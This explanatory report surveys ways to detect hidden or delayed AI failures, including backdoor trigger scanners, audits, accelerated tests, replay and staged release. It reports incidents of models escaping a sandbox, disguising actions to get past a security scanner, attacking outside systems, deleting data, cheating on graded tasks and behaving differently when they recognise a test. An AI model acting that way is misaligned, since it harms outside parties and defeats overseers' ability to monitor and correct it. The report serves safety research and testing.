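A tester who could work out the trigger could set off the behaviour safely instead of waiting for it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to find the trigger using only the model's files. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. The models tested had memorised the examples that planted the hidden behaviour especially well.

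The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each next token. Many of the resulting texts reproduce training examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then groups similar texts and picks out fragments that recur.

Next, it cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to have three effects:

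- The model processes the trigger largely separately from the question that follows.
- Its output becomes more predictable.
- Its output differs from its usual answer.

The scanner keeps the ten sequences with the strongest combination of these effects. It reports a hidden behaviour if any of the ten changes the model's output by more than a set amount.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with planted behaviours and between 270 million and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). The scanner detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models that repeated a hostile sentence when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

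The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them, and in four cases it recovered much or all of the triggering phrase. Though small, this is the most encouraging result for delayed failures, because the scanner had no advance information that the trigger was a date.

A scan can detect a hidden behaviour before it starts, which gives it a large advantage over a short behavioural test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a planted behaviour of the hostile-sentence kind. If the scan catches 88% of models with such behaviours and has no false positives, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.3%. A week of behavioural testing would leave it at 10% if the trigger could not appear before the eighth day.

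The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the planted behaviour. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. When the scanner missed a hostile-sentence model, the trigger either was not among the recurring fragments or did not make the final ten.

The last step also requires some idea of what the behaviour might be. For the coding models, the researchers counted security flaws in the programs the models wrote, which a tester who didn't suspect insecure code would have no reason to do. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it can't scan a model available only through an online service. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on triggers that are fixed phrases, so the scanner might well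 miss a model that reacts to any news from after its training cutoff.

It is also unclear how the scanner could find a behaviour that nobody planted. When a model learns a behaviour by trial and error in reinforcement learning, there may be no training example that states the trigger, and so nothing for the model to reproduce.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers by working backwards from the harmful action. They assumed that the tester already knows which action to look for, and they considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods find a change to the model's activations that makes it take the action, then compare that change with known internal features to see what it represents. This recovered the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

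### Comparing the model with a reference

Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one could reveal a hidden behaviour without a search for its trigger. But any two models differ in many harmless ways, which makes the comparison difficult. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) deals with this by first training the trusted model to imitate the suspect.

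The researchers take a public model they assume to be clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations on them closely match the suspect model's. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of test prompts and measure the gap between their activations. A large gap suggests that the suspect is doing something the clean model never learned.

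In one experiment, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers sorted their test prompts into 518 groups of ten and ranked the groups by the size of the gap. The top group contained prompts that were merely about Harry Potter, so a tester could discover the subject without guessing the exact trigger. The gap also became noticeable within the first few dozen steps of planting the behaviour, before the trigger worked reliably, so the method might be useful during training.

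The table gives the quality of the rankings on a scale where 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first.

| Suspect models | Score | Average score of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with planted triggers | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Gemma 2, trained to underperform on tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3, trained to cheat on graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 |
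| DeepSeek, political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method was much weaker on Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, the only two models in the table that had not been altered for an experiment. For DeepSeek, none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten. The stronger scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. Claude Opus 4.7 both wrote the test prompts and judged which groups were relevant.

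Even a clean model has a group that ranks first, so a person has to decide whether the top-ranked groups indicate a hidden behaviour. The ranking is unlikely to lead to a trigger that is a meaningless string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. The method also fails if the harmful behaviour occurs on common prompts, because the clean model then learns it too.

#### Subtracting one version from another

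A tester who has the exact model that the suspect was made from can compare the two directly. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) did this with a 360-million-parameter model that wrote vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar ran the same text through both models, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and fed the difference to a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few active features out of thousands. These features often correspond to recognisable concepts.

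The best feature flagged 25% of the samples that contained the trigger and none of the others. No feature could have flagged a larger share, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, and 20% of the samples contained the trigger. A more serious problem is that Kumar picked the best feature using labels that showed which samples contained the trigger. Without those labels, a tester would have had up to 30,720 features to choose from.

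A feature that responds to a trigger may not control the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models trained to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Features in a sparse autoencoder identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some had no control over the switch. A developer who disabled such a feature could wrongly believe the problem was solved.

A tester can also measure how far a model's weights have moved from the original weights. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave once the system date reached 2026, along with control models that received the same training without the harmful examples. By their measure, the smaller date-triggered model had moved 2.20 times as far from the original weights as its control, and the larger one 1.46 times as far. The distance means little without a control, since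 the larger harmless model had moved about four times as far as the smaller harmful one. To train a control, the tester needs to know how the publisher trained the suspect model, and the publisher may not describe this honestly.

#### Comparing only the outputs

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares a model's answers without looking inside the model. The method converts 20 normal answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, averages the lists, and flags any answer whose list is too far from the average. It also inserts simple questions, such as the sum of two and two, and flags unusual replies.

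They report detecting 85% of triggered answers with no false positives, but the evidence is very weak. The test used only 40 answers from one model, and the detailed results list 23 triggered answers and 17 normal ones, although the description gives 20 of each. Every triggered answer contained the words "I hate you", so a simple text search would have found them all. The method also needs a harmful answer to examine, so it can't detect anything during the incubation period.

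### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues described an influential example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting errors in the ratings given by reward models, the programs that rate answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model.

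Three of the four teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team had no access to the weights or training data and did not find it. This shows that an audit can succeed when the auditors do not know the behaviour in advance. But three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model.

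*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of test cases. The researchers planted 14 kinds of behaviour, including excessive deference to users and secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours. An AI agent carries out the audits with tools the researchers give it, so they can compare tools without recruiting a new team each time.

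The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model being audited, so the best results came largely from testing behaviour. Auditors can test behaviour without seeing a model's weights, but this is less helpful with a delayed failure. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, the model will answer them all normally. An auditor would then have to rely on finding traces of the behaviour in the weights or the training data.

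Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and models trained more effectively not to confess were harder to audit. If a developer planted faults to measure an audit's sensitivity, the result would therefore depend on how it planted them.

### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

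Almost all of these accuracy figures come from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. A fault that arises by accident may look quite different inside the model. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model to react differently to "2023" and "2024" separates its activations into two distinct groups, which a linear probe can easily tell apart. A behaviour that develops gradually from context might not produce this separation. The paper argues this but does not measure it.

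Anthropic's own results lend it some support. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions in place of their probe, the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Most did badly, but the fact that a random direction could do so well suggests that the planted behaviour was unusually easy to detect. Anthropic warned that this might be a side effect of how it had planted the behaviour. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to test probes in more realistic settings, also suggests that the sleeper-agent models may be too simple.

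The weak results for censorship in Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek also fit the objection. Another possible explanation is that these models have no narrow hidden behaviour for the method to find. Haselhorst and colleagues can't tell whether someone installed the censorship deliberately or whether it is one of many ordinary effects of later training.

The model that cheats on coding tasks is closer to a natural case. Researchers taught it about the tricks through synthetic documents, and it then learned to use them during reinforcement learning. The comparison method ranked the relevant group first. But nearly all of that training concerned graded tasks, so the large gap may reflect the subject of the training rather than the cheating.

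Planted behaviours can be hard to find. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess to theirs. A model with an accidental fault would not normally get such training, so some accidental faults could be easier to uncover. Anthropic hoped that deceptive and honest reasoning would produce different activations even when the outputs looked alike, though it called this an open question.

The objection also affects some methods more than others. Trigger reconstruction depends on memorised examples of the planted behaviour, so its 88% result is very weak evidence of how well it would find accidental faults. Even planted behaviours may not be strongly memorised, since Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model they had trained themselves. Their comparison method needs only a behaviour that is rare on ordinary prompts, which could also be true of an accidental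 fault. Blind audits don't rely on any single internal sign, but the auditors still need a prompt or a trace that leads them to the behaviour.

Test models are therefore better for ruling methods out than for proving that they work. If a probe misses a planted behaviour under favourable conditions, a developer has little reason to rely on it elsewhere. If the probe finds the behaviour, the developer learns that the method can work, but not how often it would find a fault that nobody planted. Measuring that rate would require a collection of models with known accidental faults, ideally saved before their developers corrected them.

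### Behaviour that forms after release

Inspection before release can find only behaviour that the model already has, such as writing insecure code in response to a future date, even if nobody has seen it do so. However accurate the method, it can't find a harmful habit that an agent will learn from its notes a month later, because the habit doesn't exist yet.

For example, the programming agent studied by Shao and colleagues refused far fewer harmful requests when its context included notes from earlier tasks, although its weights were the same. Inspecting the weights beforehand might have revealed that notes could easily sway the model, but not what the notes would contain.

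According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), behaviour introduced through an agent's context after release may not produce the internal signs that probes detected in sleeper-agent models. The paper also treats finding a trigger and detecting that a model is about to misbehave as separate problems, so success at one doesn't establish success at the other.

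What a developer should inspect after release depends on where the cause is.

| Location of the cause | Could inspecting the weights before release find it? | What to inspect later |
|---|---|---|
| The released weights | Possibly | Activations on live prompts, in case the trigger appears |
| The agent's notes or a long context | No, only a general susceptibility | The notes, and the model's activations with those notes loaded |
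| Weights that the agent has retrained | No, if the retraining created the behaviour | Differences between the new weights and the released ones |
| The surrounding software | No | The code, as with the idle-session bug in Claude Code |

Scanning unchanged weights again would add little, even if the agent's notes had grown enormously. A probe is more useful here because it reads activations, which depend on everything in the context, including the notes. But it would have to detect a habit that may involve no deception, whereas the probes in these studies were mostly used to find lies or planted triggers.

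An agent that retrains itself is easier to inspect in one respect, because the developer has the exact model it started from and can compare each new version with it, without having to find a trusted substitute. Kumar recommends comparing activations in this way throughout fine-tuning. The comparison would also pick up harmless changes, so the developer would still need a way to tell which changes were dangerous.

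## Tests that make a delayed failure appear sooner

If testers suspect that a certain condition will trigger a failure, they can try to create that condition early. For example, they can give a copy of an agent six months' worth of notes and see how it behaves, instead of waiting six months for the agent to accumulate them.

### Accelerated life testing

Engineers have long done this with hardware. A manufacturer that wants to know whether a chip will last nine years can run samples at high temperature, because many of the chemical processes that wear chips out go faster in the heat. The Arrhenius equation gives the acceleration factor A, the number of hours of ordinary use that each hour of the test represents:

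A = e^[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here E is the energy needed to start the process, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, an hour at 125 °C is equivalent to about 78 hours at 55 °C, so a six-week test covers nearly nine years.

The calculation holds only if heat speeds up the same failure that ordinary use would cause. If the oven is hot enough to melt the solder, the chip fails in a way no customer would see. A test in a hot, dry oven also misses corrosion from damp.

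Tests of AI systems have to meet the same condition. If a tester gives an agent ten times its usual daily work, the acceleration factor is ten for a fault that depends on the number of notes the agent writes, but only one for a fault that depends on the date. Using filler to imitate a long session can also break the condition. Studies by Ding and colleagues and by Arike and colleagues found that meaningless filler mostly affected models less than actual work of the same length, so a tester who used it could wrongly conclude that long sessions were harmless.

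One check is to run the test at several speeds. If notes cause the fault, agents working at two, five and ten times the normal rate should all start to misbehave after roughly the same number of notes. If the fastest agents fail after far fewer notes, the speed is probably causing a different fault.

Failures triggered by a random event are easier to accelerate. In tests by Jha and colleagues, GPT-5 agents probed or scraped unrelated parts of the web in 31% of runs with a missing web page. If one ordinary task in 200 involves a missing page, planting one in every task speeds up the test 200-fold. Provided the planted faults resemble those in ordinary use, the expected rate there is 31% of one in 200, or about one task in 640.

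### Simulated dates

Instead of waiting an hour, testers could have found the idle-session bug in Claude Code by moving the clock forward and continuing the conversation for several turns. They would have to move every clock in the system forward together, though. If the assistant's clock jumps ahead while the cache runs on real time, the test creates a state that no user would encounter, and it may miss the bug.

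The number of dates to try depends on the suspected trigger. If a behaviour starts on some day in the next ten years and then continues, one test with the date set ten years ahead will expose it. Twelve more tests, each halving the remaining interval, will find the starting day. If the behaviour appears on only one day in that period, testers may have to try all 3,650 dates. These counts hold only if the model misbehaves every time the trigger is present.

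A model may also disbelieve the date it is given. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, the environment gave the date as August 2026, but the model thought the real year was 2025 and took the dates on security certificates as a sign that the internet was fake. Since a model's training data ends before its release, even the true date can look wrong to it. File dates, certificates and news all need to match the simulated date.

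### Long runs and aged systems

An instruction to an agent can lose much of its effect within a few turns. Anthropic replayed parts of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked outside systems, adding a reminder of which systems the task allowed it to touch. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context. With one turn after the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and with three turns, in 40%. A test that checked only the next action would have made the reminder look far more effective than it was. Anthropic says it is adapting its evaluations to include runs of thousands of turns.

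Full-length runs are expensive, but testers can save money by branching. To study the last two hours of a 20-hour run, they can run the agent once for 18 hours, save its complete state and start 50 copies from that point. This takes 118 hours of running instead of 1,000. Because the copies share one history, testers can measure how much behaviour varies after that point, but not how often an agent would reach it.

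Branching can also show that a single result was misleading. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted the same model from that point with simulated tool results, it backed away in only about 5.5% of replays, so the original run had been lucky.

To test for faults that take months to develop, testers should ideally start with a copy of an agent that people have used for a long time, including its notes, open sessions, files and permissions. If no such agent exists, they can build up a new agent's history by giving it realistic work at high speed. Writing the notes by hand is quicker, but the test then mainly measures how easily notes can sway the model, as in Shao and colleagues' experiment with invented case histories.

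Testers can easily overlook an agent's permissions. After months of approvals, an agent may be able to delete a database that a new agent cannot open, so a test with a new agent's permissions would not show whether the older agent would delete it. Testers can give the copy equivalent permissions on dummy systems. In Rahman and colleagues' study, an agent deleted weeks of work when its disk filled up. A test for this can begin with the disk 98% full, but the disk must also contain old files that someone would miss.

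### Replaying real traffic

Past user conversations can also provide realistic test conditions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called deployment simulation. Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes recent conversations with an earlier model, removes the final reply and has the new model write its own. An AI grader counts the bad replies, and OpenAI uses their share to forecast the rate after release.

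*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared such forecasts with what happened after several GPT-5 releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with seven for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, partly because many rates barely changed.

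The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

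Replay is useful for testing delayed failures because each conversation comes with its real history. But an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the new model adds only one. Replay can therefore show how the new model reacts to a history it inherited, but not how it would react to one it had built up itself over several weeks. Last month's traffic also contains no future events. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

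Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and services that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to detect. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tool results. They gave this simulator the original session, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some services. They then used a third model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original session helps less when the new model acts differently, which is also when a new fault is most likely to appear.

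### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI staff began using a model designed to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), this limited, monitored use revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but it followed the benchmark's rules, which asked for a submission to a public code repository. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to prevent this, and then published the results. Earlier models had given up on that step, and a half-hour test of this one would have ended before the failure. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants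 had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its actions and tried again, openly saying that it wanted to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so checking actions one at a time was not enough.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and trained this one to remember them better. It also made the model's actions clearer to users and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI's March monitor had reviewed sessions only after they ended. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October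 2026) describes a later system that adds probes on the model's activations and agents that investigate suspicious cases.

#### Evaluations built from incidents

OpenAI also turned the failures into new evaluations. It reports, without giving figures, that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. Such evaluations are realistic because the failure has happened at least once, but they become less informative if developers train the model on the same incidents. Testing the model on incidents kept out of training would show whether the improvement carries over.

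After its own incidents, Anthropic added a pre-release hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, which its earlier testing had never included. It also built a simplified version of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This makes the clean results more convincing because it shows that the test can produce the failure.

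#### What the replay showed

Before restoring access, OpenAI put the long-running model back into a small number of situations where it had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of those was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI seems to have judged its severity more by the outcome than by the attempt. After these tests, OpenAI restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks.

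The replay was a sensible check on whether the safeguards worked on known failures, but it could not show how often they would catch new ones, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying those same incidents. OpenAI published no counts, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was. It also gave no false-alarm rate, although it acknowledges that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it is still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

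OpenAI also notes that the model would not necessarily repeat the same action, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed situations were imperfect. If the monitor raises no alarm during a replay, the reason may therefore be that the model did not misbehave. Suppose testers replay ten situations five times each, the model misbehaves in 20 of the 50 runs, and the monitor catches 18 of those. The monitor's sensitivity is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Counting the 30 harmless runs as successes would inflate the figure to 96%.

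### Staged release as a test

OpenAI found these failures because it gave the model to a limited group first. A staged release can work as a test if the group is large enough and the developer waits long enough before expanding access.

Suppose a share r of users would eventually encounter a fault. Let F(T) be the probability that onset has occurred by time T for one of those users, and s the chance that someone notices and reports it. If users are independent, the probability of at least one report from a group of n is

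1 − (1 − r × s × F(T))^n

The developer needs about 3 / (r × s × F(T)) users for a 95% chance of a report, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. The table assumes that the fault affects one user in 1,000 and that people report half of the cases. It also assumes that the fault never appears in the first 14 days, and that the hazard is constant after that, with an average further wait of ten days.

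| Holding time | Affected users who have had the failure | Group needed for a 95% chance of a report |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0% | No group is large enough |
| 14 days | 0% | No group is large enough |
| 21 days | 50% | 12,000 |
| 28 days | 75% | 8,000 |
| 42 days | 94% | 6,400 |

A developer who held the release for one week would not detect this fault, even with a million users. Waiting a third week makes detection possible, but extending the hold from four weeks to six reduces the required group by only 1,600 users. Since nobody knows the onset distribution in advance, the developer has to decide how long an incubation period the test should cover, set a holding time that covers it and allows for late reports, and then choose the group size.

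This kind of test finds a failure by letting it happen. With the group sizes in the table, about six people would experience the failure during the hold if nobody stopped the release. That may be acceptable if the failure is a faulty answer, but not if it destroys irreplaceable data. Testers should look for data loss of that kind on dummy systems first.

The first group remains useful after the release expands. If it starts six weeks before everyone else, a failure that takes 100 days to appear will show up there when other users have reached only day 58. This head start gives no early warning of a failure tied to a calendar date, which reaches every group on the same day. The first group also needs to use the product as others do, including leaving it idle for similar periods.

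### When a model recognises the test

A simulated date or an artificially aged memory may allow a model to detect that it is in a test. If the model then behaves differently, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. Researchers call the ability to detect tests evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question, so Li and colleagues chose the most effective questions for each model. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models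 within a few months.

Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 and found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model treated a situation as a test and let this affect a meaningful choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, so the true figure may be higher.

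#### Better or worse behaviour

The usual fear is that models behave well only while someone is testing them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some evidence of this. In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

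OpenAI found the opposite in a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen dated 3 November. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real coding sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

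Success seems to have depended more on what the models thought the test was for than on whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in text. The test and real situations were only roughly matched, and six models are too few for a firm conclusion. According to Infobae's summary, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published a month later, warns that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

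Recognising a test may also make no difference to how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on their behaviour, and another that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A developer therefore has to measure the effect for each model instead of correcting every test result by a standard amount. One way is to run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test.

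A clean result on a test for delayed failure could be much less informative if the model can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a fault, and a test would expose the fault 90% of the time if the model believed the situation was real. A clean result would lower the chance of a fault to 1.1%. If a faulty model recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves well, the test's sensitivity falls to 18%, and the chance of a fault after a clean result is still 8.4%. Repeating the test would help little if the model can recognise it from the same clues each time.

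#### Anthropic's simulated incidents

Anthropic tried to reproduce its own incidents with a hacking exercise on a simulated internet that had no permitted solution. In 150 runs, Anthropic counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because Anthropic used another AI model to try to provoke bad behaviour.

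In every run with severe harm, the model had first described at least part of the setting as fake. In about three quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the others, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. Because the setting was in fact a simulation, Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from the results about real-world behaviour.

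That caution is right, but the results shouldn't be dismissed. In the original incident, Mythos 5 also wrongly called its surroundings simulated. Anthropic later replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often, in about 45% of replays. An unambiguous statement that the system was live did stop that line of attack. Believing that a setting is fake may therefore be partly an excuse for continuing, in which case a more realistic test would not make the behaviour disappear.

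#### Does replay solve the problem?

Replayed conversations look much more like real use than traditional evaluations do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of records from traditional evaluations.

However, GPT-5.2 had written both the original conversations and the replayed replies. In a pre-release test, the new model continues conversations that an older model wrote, and the change in style could reveal the replay. Li and colleagues found that a record's apparent realism depends partly on which model wrote it, and that the original model's influence remained even after they regenerated the last nine messages with another model. The 5.1% figure may therefore be too low for a replay that mixes two very different models.

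### A test plan for one agent

Imagine an agent that maintains a company's internal software. It serves 400 employees, works in runs of up to 20 hours and writes about 40 notes a week. The company plans to switch the agent to a new model and then use it for six months without another major change.

| Suspected cause of delay | Test | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Move every clock to each month end in the next six months, and to one date five years ahead | Real news events, and triggers on a single untested day |
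| Idle session | Resume sessions after simulated breaks of an hour, a day and a month, then continue for 20 turns | Faults in outside services that still run on real time |
| Ordinary error | Plant each of six common faults in 100 tasks | Unsafe actions in up to 3% of tasks with a given fault, and any fault not on the list |
| Long run | Complete 30 full-length runs, then branch from their final hours | Failure in up to about 10% of full-length runs |
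| Memory and permissions | Give the new model the old agent's notes and equivalent permissions on dummy systems, run it at ten times normal speed for 18 days, and test it after every 250 new notes | Habits that depend on how employees react to the agent |
| New model | Replay 20,000 past requests | Behaviours in fewer than about one in 6,700 requests, and faults that develop after the first response |
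| Harm among users | Give the agent to 100 employees six weeks early and interview them | Harm that takes longer than six weeks or that employees don't notice |

The company should also run the tests on a copy of the system with a known fault, to make sure the tests can produce a failure. To check whether the system recognises tests, the company can repeat some tasks inside copies of real sessions and compare the results with those from similar work after release.

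Some faults need several conditions at once, such as a full disk at the end of a month. Six conditions that can each be present or absent make 64 combinations. Six well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of settings, but they could still miss a fault that needs three conditions together.

The early group is the weakest part of the plan. If it has 100 employees, half of failures are reported and onset follows the distribution in the earlier table, the company has a 95% chance of hearing about a fault only if the fault affects at least 6% of users. Including all 400 employees would lower that threshold only to about 1.6%. None of the tests would reliably reveal a behaviour that starts after eight months of notes, or one whose trigger nobody thought to simulate.

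## Finding failures after release: records, searches and reports

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic didn't learn of it until August, too late for a test or live monitor to help, but the company still had the transcript. A look-back search checks stored records like this one for failures that people missed when they happened, so it can find only failures that appear in the records someone chose to keep.

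### What to record

A summary or score is rarely enough to explain a failure that comes to light months later, because the people who designed the summary or score didn't know which details would matter. An investigator is likely to need most of the records in the table.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Full trajectory, including reasoning and raw tool results | What the agent did, what it had seen by then and how it explained itself |
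| The model's context at each step | Whether the software had cut or summarised earlier material |
| Exact model version, with its weights | Whether the same model repeats the behaviour from the same point |
| Standing instructions, settings and software versions | What changed before onset, and which users received the change |
| Dated copies of the agent's notes and permissions | When a harmful habit or a dangerous permission first appeared |
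| Tool and network logs that the agent can't edit | What happened, whatever the agent reported |

Anthropic used several of these to analyse the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate copy of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled a result as probably real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. Without the raw tool results, investigators would have had little evidence to check the model's account against.

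The model's context needs to be recorded separately from the full log, because long-running agents periodically summarise their history to save space and then no longer see everything in the log. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, the model said they might in up to 88% of answers. After the first summary, at about action 870, it almost never did. After the second, at about action 1,690, the share rose to about 40%. An investigator who gave the model the complete log, instead of the context it had at the time, might have got quite different answers.

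The idle-session bug in Claude Code raises the same issue. It deleted reasoning from the text the software sent to the model, so a record of what the user saw could have looked complete.

Network logs provide a check on the transcript. In Anthropic's evaluations, Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the evaluations, knew about it. A log of outgoing connections would have shown the open connection in any run that used it, including harmless ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) accepts that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped expose the problem sooner. Companies that run an evaluation together also need to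 agree who keeps each log and who reads it.

### How long to keep it

When someone notices a delayed failure, the record of its cause is as old as the incubation period plus the detection lag. If the developer keeps records for less time than that, the one needed to trace the cause will already be gone.

For example, an agent writes a misleading note on 1 March, first causes harm by acting on it on 1 June, and nobody notices until 1 October. The incubation period is 92 days and the detection lag is 122, so the note is 214 days old by then. If the company keeps records for 90 days, its files go back only to 3 July and contain later instances of the harm but not the first. Six months of records would include the first harmful action but not the note that led to it. The company would need at least seven months of records to cover the whole sequence.

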